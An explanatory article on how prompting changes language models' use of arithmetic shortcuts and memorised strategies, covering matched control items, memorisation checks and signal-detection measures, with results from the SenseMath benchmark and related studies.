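# Shortcuts and memorised strategies that language models use only when prompted

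## What does it mean for a shortcut to appear only when a prompt asks for it?

A language model can often solve an arithmetic or logic problem in several ways, and the wording of the prompt, the written request it responds to, affects which one it uses. Models use some methods mainly when the prompt asks for them. For example, a model may multiply two numbers the long way, but do the same multiplication in one line once the prompt mentions mental arithmetic. It may then try the one-line method on numbers where it saves no work. A test can therefore miss an ability if it never asks for the strategy, but asking can give the impression that the model would have used the strategy anyway.

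*SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), contains many pairs of problems like 98 × 14 and 73 × 14. A solver can work out 98 × 14 digit by digit, adding 8 × 14 = 112 and 90 × 14 = 1,260 to get 1,372. It is quicker to treat 98 as 100 − 2 and calculate 1,400 − 28, which gives the same answer. The problem 73 × 14 can also be written as (100 − 27) × 14, but that leaves 27 × 14 to calculate, which is about as much work as the original problem. In that kind of test, 73 × 14 serves as a matched control item, meaning that it has the same template and size as 98 × 14 but lacks the factor just below a round number that makes the shortcut work.

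The two problems can be used to distinguish three abilities. The first is carrying out a strategy, which a model does if the prompt tells it to round 98 up to 100 and correct for it, and the response arrives at 1,372. The second is choosing the strategy unasked, when the prompt says only "What is 98 × 14?" The third is knowing when the strategy fits, which shows in whether the model avoids using it on 73 × 14. "Choosing" and "knowing" here describe only what appears in the responses, not any deliberation that may lie behind them. Explicit prompting is an instruction or hint that asks for a kind of strategy or points to its source. Spontaneous use is use of the strategy when the prompt asks only for a solution. An applicability judgement is a model's decision, before solving, about whether the strategy fits. Over-application is use of the strategy on problems where it does not fit.

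A model can learn a method without learning when to use it. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) showed this in *Select and Improve* with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026. They taught it to solve arithmetic puzzles of two to five steps. Forward reasoning applies the steps in order, which suits puzzles that give the starting number and ask for the result. Backward reasoning undoes the steps from the end, which suits puzzles that give the result and ask for the starting number. Versions of the model that learned one method solved nearly all the puzzles it suited and about 55 to 65% of the others. Another version learned both methods from examples that assigned them at random. It solved about 80% of the puzzles overall, no better than the versions that learned only one method.

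If π(s | x) is the probability that the response to problem x uses strategy s, and a(s, x) is the model's accuracy when it does, then its overall accuracy on x is the sum of π(s | x) · a(s, x) over the strategies. A model that chooses with equal probability between a method that always works and one that works 60% of the time scores 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.80, which is about what the two-method model scored. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then trained the two-method model further, rewarding only correct final answers, and it reached at least 95% on longer puzzles. It could already carry out both methods, and most of the gain came from matching the method to the puzzle.

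How often a strategy appears is also a poor guide to whether a model can use it on request. In *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) extracted strategies from human-written and model-written solutions to competition problems. They then gave the strategies, one at a time, as hints to two compact models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The strategies that solvers used most did not reliably raise accuracy as hints. Similar triangles and prime factorisation, for example, worked better as hints when they came from human solutions, though they were less common in the models' own solutions. Liang and colleagues scored only final answers, so a hint could count as a success even if the model solved the problem some other way.

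### Two meanings of "shortcut"

The trick with 98 × 14 is an efficient shortcut, a valid method that uses the structure of a problem to avoid most of the work. Much of the machine-learning literature uses "shortcut" for something close to the opposite. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder or different conditions. In its toy example, a small image network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes, so it did no better than guessing once the stars and moons moved. This is a cue-based shortcut, which reaches an answer from a surface feature that tends to accompany it, without doing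 the task.

Current systems learn such cues too. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) added an arbitrary marker to the factual questions used to train an agent, a model that can call tools such as a search engine. The agent then made many needless searches on maths problems that contained the marker.

So "the model took a shortcut" can be praise or a complaint, and papers do not always make clear which. It helps to ask whether the method would still give the right answer if the accompanying features changed. Subtracting 2 × 14 from 1,400 would, because it equals 98 × 14 whatever the page looks like.

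Some shortcuts fall between a valid procedure and a mere coincidence of surface features. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes a path-finding puzzle in which the learned shortcut misuses features that do matter to the task. It also cites research on how language models add three-digit numbers by looking only one digit ahead for a carry. In 147 + 255, a solver using this method to fill in the hundreds digit sees 4 + 5 = 9 in the tens, expects no carry and writes 3. But the units carry into the tens, which then carry into the hundreds, so the sum is 402. The method usually works for two numbers but breaks down as more numbers are added.

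A memorised strategy is a procedure or answer pattern that the model recalls from training because the problem looks familiar. For example, a model asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 can answer 5,050 without adding anything, because that sum appears in many textbooks. An abstract rule is a procedure stated in terms of variables, and it holds whatever names, numbers or symbols replace them. In this example, the rule is that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. The memorised answer and the rule both give 5,050 for the textbook question. If the question is changed to the sum from 2 to 100, the memorised answer is wrong by one, but the rule gives the correct answer of 5,049 once the missing 1 is subtracted. This is an example of transfer, which is success on new problems that follow the same rule as familiar ones but look different.

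These terms can apply to either sense of shortcut. A model might produce (100 − 2) × 14 by applying the general rule (a − b) × c = ac − bc, or by recalling a trick for numbers that end in 98, and we can't tell which from a single correct answer. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by reshuffling the names of the numbers 0 to 10 for every puzzle, so that 7 might appear as "e10" and a remembered sum such as 7 + 3 would not match the text.

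### Where the strategies come from, and what a prompt changes

A language model first learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The many people who wrote that text solved similar problems in different ways, so a model that predicts it well must be able to continue in any of those ways. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, showed this by training very small models from scratch on known mixtures of solved maths problems, drawn from collections that each had their own recognisable format. One model with 150 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) wrote 62% of its solutions in the style of one collection and 28% in the style of another.

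Later training tends to narrow the range. Zhao and colleagues followed the first stage with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers found by trial and error, and the model quickly settled on the style it had used 28% of the time. When they doubled the amount of the rival collection in the original mixture, the model settled on the rival style instead, although that style had initially been the less accurate of the two, and the model ended up performing worse. Larger models, with one billion parameters, tended towards solutions in ordinary language. These are formats more than strategies, and the models are tiny by 2026 standards. Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to assume that a model's default method is its best.

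Researchers disagree about whether later training can also create strategies. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new ones emerge in their experiments. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), another controlled study, reports that the original training text may supply only components, such as single steps and short chains of steps, which reinforcement learning then compresses into higher-level strategies. If so, a strategy that a prompt brings out need not have appeared whole in the original text.

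A prompt changes the text that the model has to continue, which changes the probability of each strategy without altering this training. If c is an added instruction such as "use easy calculations", the probability of strategy s moves from π(s | x) to π(s | x, c). The best-known case is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its steps before the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did this by putting worked examples in the prompt. In its opening illustration, Roger starts with five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. Instead of giving only the answer, 11, the prompt includes the steps that two cans make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. With such examples, the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models, since superseded, more than doubled their scores on a set of school maths problems, while models below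 roughly 100 billion parameters gained nothing.

Developers have since trained reasoning models to write out their working, often at length, before they answer, whether or not the prompt mentions steps. Users can no longer switch this off on several leading systems. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests to turn it off, and Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, lists Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models that also reject them. This limits what older experiments can establish, because many of them used small models or turned the reasoning off. A model that tries several approaches before it replies may well find the quick route to 98 × 14 without a hint. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because OpenAI hides the reasoning text and Anthropic returns a summary at most.

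### Three patterns

A strategy can appear without a prompt asking for it. *Are More Tokens Rational? (2026)* gives an example from DeepSeek and Qwen models, none of them a late-2026 flagship. The models had to work out which two of several variables controlled an outcome. With fewer than about four variables to choose from, they mostly ran through the possible pairs. With more, they shifted towards taking the trials one at a time and eliminating whatever each one ruled out. The pattern differed for some logical rules, such as exclusive-or.

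A model may also use a strategy mainly when the prompt asks for it, as with the efficient shortcut for 98 × 14. The model can carry out the shortcut, at least on suitable problems, but seldom does so when the prompt asks only for the answer.

In the remaining pattern, familiar wording triggers a strategy that nobody asked for. For example, a model can still give the famous answer to a famous riddle after one decisive detail has been changed. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes the general weakness as a failure to suppress a default response, with models often sticking to learned patterns when the context has shifted. It lists next-word training among the suspected causes, because that training favours completing a common pattern over working through the case at hand. The prompt then has to suppress a strategy that would otherwise appear,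 whereas with 98 × 14 it has to elicit one.

The same model can show all of these patterns, even on one topic. Each pattern describes a combination of model, problem and wording, so one model may use a strategy by default that another uses only when the prompt asks for it.

### A matter of degree

π(s | x) is seldom zero, as "only under explicit prompting" would literally require. Even in *SenseMath*, five models, which did not include the leading systems of late 2026, used arithmetic shortcuts unasked in 20 to 39% of their responses to four-digit problems. Researchers call this figure the shortcut-usage rate, the share of responses that use a shortcut on problems where one is available. An intermediate rate such as 30% could mean that the model always uses the shortcut on 30% of problems, or that it uses it 30% of the time on every problem. Only repeated runs of the same problem can distinguish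 the two.

The unprompted rate also depends on which requests count as unprompted. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how often models write out their working. They asked 29 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models of up to 35 billion parameters for the final answer alone, and counted the replies that ran past 16 tokens, or word pieces. On school maths problems, 43% of replies did, with rates for individual models ranging from 0 to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention working, nearly every reply ran long. When it forbade any working "under any circumstances", a third of replies still ran long. Length overstates the reasoning somewhat, since only 63% of the long replies to the original request contained a real step towards the answer. Showing the models five solved questions with bare answers cut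 the share of long replies from about 44% to 4%.

The apparent benefit of asking a model to think step by step can change severalfold depending on the comparison. Ariel and colleagues also tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship, with its reasoning mode off. When asked for only the answer, it still replied at length to 79% of competition maths questions. Asking it to think step by step raised its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points compared with those replies. The researchers then began the answer for the model and cut it off after 16 tokens, which left no room for working. Compared with that baseline, the same request raised accuracy by 16.0 points.

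## How do tests tell a memorised strategy from a general rule?

Researchers can seldom tell from a correct answer whether a model recalled it or worked it out from a rule, so they change the problem or the prompt in ways that should affect recall and rule-following differently.

### Changing the problem

Matched control items help to separate recall from rule-following. A model that rounds up on 98 × 14 only because the problem resembles others where rounding up appeared will tend to round up on 73 × 14 too. A model that follows a rule of rounding up only when one factor is just below a round number will do so on 98 × 14 but not on 73 × 14. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to 30 riddles, removing the trick from each by changing a few words. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible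 because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no puzzle.

A pair like this can mislead if one surface detail reveals the answer. A model that rounded up whenever a problem contained the number 98 would pass the arithmetic test above. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, avoided this by testing every combination of two details. Their questions ask whether it is wise to use a humidifier, or a dehumidifier, in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. Each tool suits one of the rooms, so neither the tool nor the room alone reveals the answer. An arithmetic test could similarly include 98 ÷ 7, where rounding 98 up doesn't help.

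A test can also keep the rule and change how the problem looks. The sum of the numbers from 1 to 137 follows the same formula as the sum to 100, but few textbooks print the answer, 9,453. New symbols change the problem's appearance even more. For example, a problem might define a ◇ b as a × b + b and ask for 99 ◇ 37. Since a × b + b = (a + 1) × b, the answer is 100 × 37 = 3,700, and a model's training data is unlikely to include the problem in that form. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used a program to generate random arithmetic expressions after the release of the Qwen2.5 models they were testing, so those models could not have memorised them. However, new numbers can also make a problem harder. A lower score on the sum to 137 may only mean that 137 × 138 is harder to multiply than 100 × 101.

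When a test changes the wording of a problem, it can also be unclear how much the new version differs from the old one. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked people and models whether someone had broken a rule. In one case, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent noisy disturbances. A guest with a quiet guide dog breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose, and a guest with a badly behaved monkey does the reverse. They compared published cases with new ones written after the models' training data ended. The first experiment tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B, all since superseded. In both sets of cases, all four models' judgements depended on both wording and purpose. The models gave the wording less weight in the new cases, and so did the human participants, which nobody had predicted. These results are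 good evidence against word-for-word recall of published answers, but weaker evidence against recall of a pattern, because the new cases follow the old ones closely. For example, the guide dog becomes a service dog and the monkey becomes a parrot.

### Changing the prompt

Psychologists faced the same problem with people. In the choice/no-choice method, which *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems* credits to Siegler and Lemaire, participants choose their own strategy in one condition and must use a given one in the other. *Processes in arithmetic strategy selection* gives the example of estimating 36 × 52, where rounding both numbers down (30 × 50 = 1,500) comes closer to the exact product of 1,872 than rounding both up (40 × 60 = 2,400). The no-choice condition shows how well someone carries out each strategy across all the problems, which free choice cannot show because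 people may save a strategy for the problems that suit it.

Researchers can give a language model the same items under three prompts. A neutral prompt contains only a request for a solution, with or without its steps, and is used to measure how often the model uses shortcuts spontaneously. An encouraging prompt is used to request a kind of strategy. Zhuang and colleagues ask for "only easy calculations" and mention intuition, number sense and estimation, without naming any particular shortcut. A forbidding prompt rules out estimation, rounding and shortcuts, mainly to check the measurement. If the measured rate of shortcut use stays high under the ban, the counting is probably faulty. If each request starts a new conversation, the model has no memory of earlier attempts, so practice cannot affect the comparison as it can with people.

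The comparison needs a record of the strategy as well as the answer, because a model can reach 1,372 by long multiplication, or try the shortcut and make a mistake. Fascendini and colleagues therefore had a second model score accuracy and classify the reasoning separately. A person classified 240 of the same responses, and agreement on the type of reasoning had a kappa of 0.81 to 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Asking the solver which method it used would take less work, but people may over-report conspicuous strategies and under-report quick ones, according to *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, and there is no reason to assume that models report more accurately.

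A tester can also check separately whether a model can state a rule, apply it and recognise where it doesn't apply. For example, the tester might ask for a formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers, for the sum from 1 to 137, and whether the formula works for 3, 5, 9 and 12. A model may recite the formula but fail to use it, or it may get every such sum right but also use the formula on lists where it doesn't apply. Each question should go in a separate conversation, because a formula stated in the first answer would act as a hint for the second.

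### Checking for memorised text

Researchers test whether a model has memorised a problem by giving it the opening and checking whether it supplies the rest. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of them and answered 53.6% correctly, even though part of each question was missing. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none and answered 2% correctly. Both models are small and old by late-2026 standards.

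The result depends on how much of each problem the model is given. The Qwen model completed 65.8% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 80% of each, and 39.2% when given the first 40%. A short opening may not be enough to identify the problem, but if the opening is too long, the remaining text may be a stock ending that any reader could guess.

A model can complete a passage word for word even if that exact passage wasn't in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found passages that the models could complete word for word. They then deleted those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. Near-copies of some passages had remained in the data, and others were easy to predict,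 such as counting sequences. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), an attempt to repeat the experiment with the small model OLMo-2-1B, many of the passages the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. Near-copies matter less in research on strategies than in a copyright case, because a model that has seen a near-copy of a maths problem may well have seen its solution.

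A model that can't complete a problem's text may still remember the answer or the usual method. Even when it does remember the problem, it may still work out the answer. The completion check is therefore more informative when researchers combine it with altered items. If the model is relying on memory, it should do best on the originals it remembers best, and worst on the altered versions of those same problems.

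### Comparing the gains

Suppose that a model answers 60% of shortcut items and 55% of matched controls correctly under a neutral prompt. Under an encouraging prompt, it answers 80% and 65%. The 20-point rise on the shortcut items looks impressive, but the controls rose by 10 points without having a shortcut. The contrast of contrasts subtracts one gain from the other:

(80 − 60) − (65 − 55) = 10 percentage points

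Only these 10 points are evidence that the shortcut itself helped, and even they may be due to chance. If the test has 100 items of each kind and the four scores vary independently, the standard error of the contrast is about 9 points, so a true effect of zero could easily produce this result. Comparing four scores in this way requires far more items than comparing two.

Raw gains also depend on how much room there is to improve. A model that starts at 96% can gain at most 4 points. Normalised gain expresses the improvement as a share of the available room:

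(prompted − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The formula gives (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50 for the shortcut items and (0.65 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.22 for the controls. It exaggerates small changes when the starting score is near 100%. A rise from 96% to 98% also counts as 0.50, though it is only two more correct items in a hundred, and a fall from 98% to 90% counts as −4. It is safer to read the result alongside the raw scores.

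### How a prompt can raise use without improving discrimination

Accuracy leaves open whether the model uses the shortcut in the right places. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates that question from how readily the model uses the shortcut at all. Here a hit is use of the shortcut on an item where it works, and a false alarm is use of it on a control. The theory defines two quantities:

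d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model's use of the shortcut separates the two kinds of item, with 0 meaning not at all. The criterion, c, measures bias. A positive c means that the model is reluctant to use the shortcut, and a negative c means that it uses it readily. In this invented example, the prompt changes only the bias:

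| Prompt | Use on shortcut items | Use on controls | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 16% | 0 − (−1) = 1 | −½(0 − 1) = 0.5 |
| Encouraging | 84% | 50% | 1 − 0 = 1 | −½(1 + 0) = −0.5 |

The encouraging prompt raises use by 34 points on both kinds of item, so it makes the model more likely to use the shortcut but no more selective about when to use it. A test with few controls could hide this. If 80 of 100 items have a shortcut, the model's share of right choices rises from about 57% to 77%. If only 50 have one, the share stays at 67%. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a model judges building damage, makes the same point about tests that contain many unsafe buildings.

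The contrast of contrasts can also mislead when researchers apply it to usage rates. Suppose that use of a shortcut rises from 16% to 50% on shortcut items and from 2% to 16% on controls. The contrast is 34 − 14 = 20 points, which suggests that the model has become better at selecting when to use the shortcut. But d′, which measures how well the model separates the two kinds of item, falls slightly from about 1.06 to 0.99. The contrast is positive because the same shift in bias changes a percentage less when it is near 0 or 100.

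Real prompts can produce an even less selective pattern than the invented example. On four-digit problems, Zhuang and colleagues found that encouragement raised Qwen3-8B's rate of shortcut use from 37% to 86%, but also raised the rate on controls from 25% to 88%. By the formula, d′ fell from about 0.34 to −0.10. The model is small, and the test included none of the leading systems of late 2026.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, studied more recent models in another field. They varied the system prompts given to 13 models and recorded which requests the models refused. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit, and refusing a safe one counted as a false alarm. After allowing for differences between models, the kind of prompt accounted for about 29% of the remaining variation in bias (c) and 8% of that in discriminability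 (d′). In every model, c was lower under prompts to refuse harmful requests than under prompts to answer directly. The raw shifts were closer in size. Average c differed by 0.25 between those two kinds of prompt, and average d′ differed by 0.21 between another pair. The evidence that prompts affect bias more than discriminability therefore comes largely from how consistent the change in bias was. The 13 models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which are close to the leading systems of late 2026, but these two answered only about 30 requests under each prompt. Refusing a request is also a different kind of decision from choosing a way to multiply.

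Calculating d′ requires a correction when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is infinite at those values. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials, so that 24 out of 24 becomes 24.5 out of 25, as in *Evaluation of a Frequency-Lowering Algorithm for Adults With High-Frequency Hearing Loss*. This gives z ≈ 2.05, while a perfect 240 out of 240 gives z ≈ 2.87, so the corrected score depends partly on the length of the test. The formula for d′ also assumes an equal spread of evidence for both kinds of item, but Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found unequal spreads in all three small models tested. With unequal spreads, a change in bias alone can alter d′. If two prompts have very different usage rates, a small difference in d′ is therefore weak evidence that the model tells the items apart better under one of them.

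Yes-or-no questions can't be taken at face value, because they add a bias. A model that answers "yes" whenever a prompt asks whether a shortcut would help may be a poor judge of shortcuts, or it may favour the word "yes". Dong and colleagues separated judgement from word preference in their tool questions by reversing some of them, as in "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "no" meant using the tool. For example, if a model's measured reluctance to use the tool is 3 with the usual wording and 1 with the reversed wording, its underlying reluctance is half the sum, 2, and its preference for "no" is half the difference, 1. In 4 of the 16 open-weight models they tested this way, a preference for "no" explained nearly all of the apparent reluctance. None of the 16 was a leading system of late 2026.

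### What else changes with the prompt

A prompt that encourages a shortcut often changes the length of the answer as well as the strategy. Zhuang and colleagues ask for step-by-step reasoning in their neutral prompt and "brief reasoning" in the encouraging one, so a difference in accuracy could come from the amount of reasoning. A fairer comparison would add a prompt that asks for brief reasoning without mentioning intuition or estimation.

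Length matters more when the test cuts responses off. Zhuang and colleagues stopped every response at 512 tokens. The open-weight models reached this limit before finishing on 30 to 60% of items under the forbidding prompt, which requires every calculation digit by digit. An unfinished response usually counts as wrong, even if its working is sound. If a model is right 90% of the time when it finishes, but the limit cuts off 30% of its responses, it will score about 63%. A prompt that makes it write less could raise its score by 27 points without making its calculations more reliable. Controls reveal part of this effect, since the limit cuts off long working there too. Reporting the share of unfinished responses, or raising the limit, addresses it more directly.

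The judge may also misclassify ordinary calculations as shortcuts. Zhuang and colleagues' judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was told to treat skipped calculation steps as a sign of a shortcut and detailed working as a sign against one, but the encouraging prompt asks for brief answers, so even an ordinary calculation may skip steps. When a person classified 100 of the responses, the person's shortcut rates and the judge's were correlated across models and prompts (0.85) but differed by 18.7 percentage points on average. The person usually found more shortcuts, partly because the judge often did not count rounding 4,770 to 4,800 as one. This comparison supports the finding that encouragement greatly increases shortcut use, but the exact rates are less reliable.

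Hiding the prompt from the judge removes one source of bias. Gupta and Tanwisuth showed their judge only the response, and asked it for three judgements, each with differently worded instructions. But a response may still repeat phrases from the prompt. A model told to rely on number sense may write "using number sense" above an ordinary long multiplication.

A control may have a shortcut that its designers overlooked. One of the published controls in Zhuang and colleagues' benchmark is 47 × 40. Neither number is close to 100, but 47 × 4 = 188, and adding a zero gives 1,880. A model that takes this route has made a good choice, but the test may record that choice as a false alarm. The researchers checked the benchmark with a program that used only the intended shortcuts and no exact arithmetic. It scored at least 70% on shortcut items and about 25% on controls, the score expected from guessing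 among four options. This is good evidence that the controls block the intended shortcuts, but it can't rule out others.

The riddle experiment had the same problem. Fascendini and colleagues planned to accept one answer per riddle, then found that some altered riddles still had a valid inventive answer and some originals had a literal one. They scored the responses both ways, and their main conclusions held in both cases.

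### Does prompted success show a latent ability?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a well-designed test in which a model uses a strategy correctly when prompted but rarely otherwise. Zhuang and colleagues describe number sense as "latent" in the models they tested, meaning that the models already have the ability but need a prompt to activate it. On this view, results from a neutral prompt understate the model's ability.

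Some evidence from training fits the idea that a model can have a behaviour without showing it by default. In inoculation prompting, developers train a model on examples of an unwanted behaviour together with an instruction that asks for it, so that the behaviour appears less often when the instruction is absent. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that some other prompts bring the behaviour back. These prompts tend to put the model into an internal state similar to the one in training, and this similarity predicts the effect better than similar wording does. The experiments covered two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models and found only a correlation. They don't show whether the model has stored a general rule or a set of remembered patterns.

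Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, takes the other side in a theoretical paper about economic games. People playing these games systematically depart from the textbook solution, for instance by rejecting unfair offers that would still earn them money. Teo argues that people do this because their capacity to compute is limited, whereas a model retrieves the textbook solution from its training text and so doesn't depart from it. Teo attributes a model's departures when prompted to retrieval as well, because the training text also contains many examples of people behaving this way, which the model can recombine. Applied to arithmetic, the argument would be that the prompt "use easy calculations" leads the model to retrieve worked examples of mental arithmetic.

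The reply is right that a prompted success can't settle the matter by itself, because both accounts predict it. But if every prompted success counts as retrieval, none could count against the theory. Teo does name results that would count against it. One is the human pattern appearing in familiar games when the prompt doesn't invite it. Another is the same pattern appearing in new games, if researchers first check that the games are absent from the major public training datasets. Teo also proposes testing at least five paraphrases of each game, reasoning that retrieved behaviour should vary with the wording.

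The same approach would work for shortcuts, using problems in a new form. One such problem is 99 ◇ 37, which equals 100 × 37, and a matched control is 72 ◇ 37, which equals 73 × 37, so the shortcut saves little. The prompt should ask for an easy method without describing one, because following supplied steps shows only that the model can follow them. If the model has a general ability, it should use the shortcut mainly on 99 ◇ 37, and the prompt should help about as much with ◇ as with ordinary multiplication, even when reworded. If the model depends on remembered examples, the prompt should help less as the problems look less like those examples, and the benefit should change with the wording.

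This would not persuade someone who counts any use of something learned in training as retrieval. A model that solves 99 ◇ 37 has presumably learned from its training text that ab + b = (a + 1)b, but that is still an abstract rule. Evidence bears on the dispute only if "retrieval" is defined more narrowly, as success that depends on resemblance to particular examples.

In that narrower sense, the evidence so far is mixed. The models tested by Nunes and colleagues applied rules sensibly to new cases without any hint about strategy, which counts against retrieval, though the cases stayed close to published ones. *Beyond Math* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) found signs of heavier dependence on memory in three older models, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek V3. On questions about stories, their accuracy held up when a prompt steered them towards selective, relevant recall, but fell by as much as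 45.2% when word-for-word recall was restricted. Jiang and Ferraro conclude that the models depend strongly on surface recall. The size of the fall may overstate this, because a restriction that blocks recall could also make the task harder for a model that was reasoning.

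## Do models use arithmetic shortcuts without being told to?

The five models that Zhuang and colleagues tested used arithmetic shortcuts without being told to in fewer than 40% of their responses to four-digit problems. When a prompt encouraged easy calculations, the share rose to between 68% and 86%. The share rose at least as steeply on problems designed to have no shortcut. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. None was a leading system of late 2026, and responses were limited to 512 tokens, too few for the long reasoning that such systems do.

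Their benchmark tests number sense, a term from mathematics education. The definition they adopt combines a general understanding of numbers and operations with an inclination to use it flexibly. A model that uses shortcuts only on request would not meet this definition, however well it carries them out, because it would lack the inclination.

Psychologists also use "number sense" to mean an approximate feel for quantity. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, links this meaning to Stanislas Dehaene's work on how people represent rough magnitudes. A model can have this feel for quantity without using shortcuts. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) had small models answer multiplication problems immediately, without intermediate steps. Qwen3.5-2B got 44% of the products wrong, but its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. This result is weak evidence of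 whether the model would rewrite 98 as 100 − 2.

### How the benchmark varies the problems

The problems cover eight kinds of shortcut:

| Kind | Example | What the shortcut does |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude estimation | 10,200 × 9,800 | rounds both numbers to a power of ten |
| Structural | 99 × 37 | calculates 3,700 − 37 |
| Relative distance | 10/11 or 11/12? | compares how far each is from 1 |
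| Cancellation | 71 + 28 − 27 | replaces 28 − 27 with 1 |
| Compatible numbers | 248 × 4,012 | calculates 250 × 4,000 |
| Landmark comparison | 49% of a number | treats 49% as about half |
| Equation reasoning | 23 + 22 = ? + 18 | moves 18 to the other side |
| Option elimination | 70 × 16 | rules out options that don't end in 0 |

Some of these shortcuts are exact, such as 3,700 − 37. Others give only an approximation. All the questions are multiple-choice, so an approximation is enough when the wrong options are far from the right one.

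Zhuang and colleagues wrote 50 templates for each of the eight kinds and filled them with numbers of two, four, eight and sixteen digits. At each length, a template has a strong version with a clean shortcut, a weak version whose shortcut still leaves some calculation, and a control with no intended shortcut. This makes 8 × 50 × 4 × 3 = 4,800 items, or 400 for each combination of length and version. Longer numbers are meant to make ordinary calculation harder but leave the shortcut just as easy. For example, 11/12 is larger than 10/11 because it is closer to 1, and the same observation shows that 1111/1112 is larger than 1110/1111.

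Every model answered every item once under each of the three prompts (neutral, encouraging and forbidding shortcuts), for a total of 72,000 responses. Because the models always chose the most probable next token, the rates do not show how close a model came to using a different method.

### Shortcut use with and without encouragement

Encouragement raised use sharply in all five models, but most of them lost whatever selectivity they had. These are the rates on four-digit problems, with d′ calculated from them:

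| Model | Neutral: shortcut items / controls | d′ | Encouraged: shortcut items / controls | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20% / 1% | 1.5 | 68% / 70% | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% / 18% | 0.3 | 77% / 78% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 39% / 33% | 0.2 | 86% / 92% | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% / 25% | 0.3 | 86% / 88% | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% / 24% | 0.2 | 78% / 69% | 0.3 |

GPT-4.1-mini's behaviour changed the most between prompts. Under the neutral prompt, it seldom used shortcuts, and when it did, the problem nearly always allowed one. When encouraged to use shortcuts, it used them on about 70% of problems, whether or not the problem allowed one. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model that, when encouraged, still used shortcuts more often on problems that allowed them.

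These rates partly measure whether a model followed the prompt. The encouraging prompt asks for estimation, and the judge model's instructions count estimation as a shortcut but exclude answers that calculate exact values. The judge could therefore reject a response that calculates 98 × 14 as 1,400 − 28, yet accept a rough guess on a control.

The person who checked 100 of the responses used a definition closer to that of an efficient shortcut. It included rewriting a number to simplify the calculation, but not ordinary expansions such as 4,386 = 4,000 + 300 + 80 + 6. By that definition, 40% of responses to the neutral prompt and 88% of responses to the encouraging one used a shortcut, so the rise is still large. The claim that models use shortcuts in fewer than 40% of cases is less secure, because with about 50 responses per prompt, the person's 40% figure could easily be off by 10 points.

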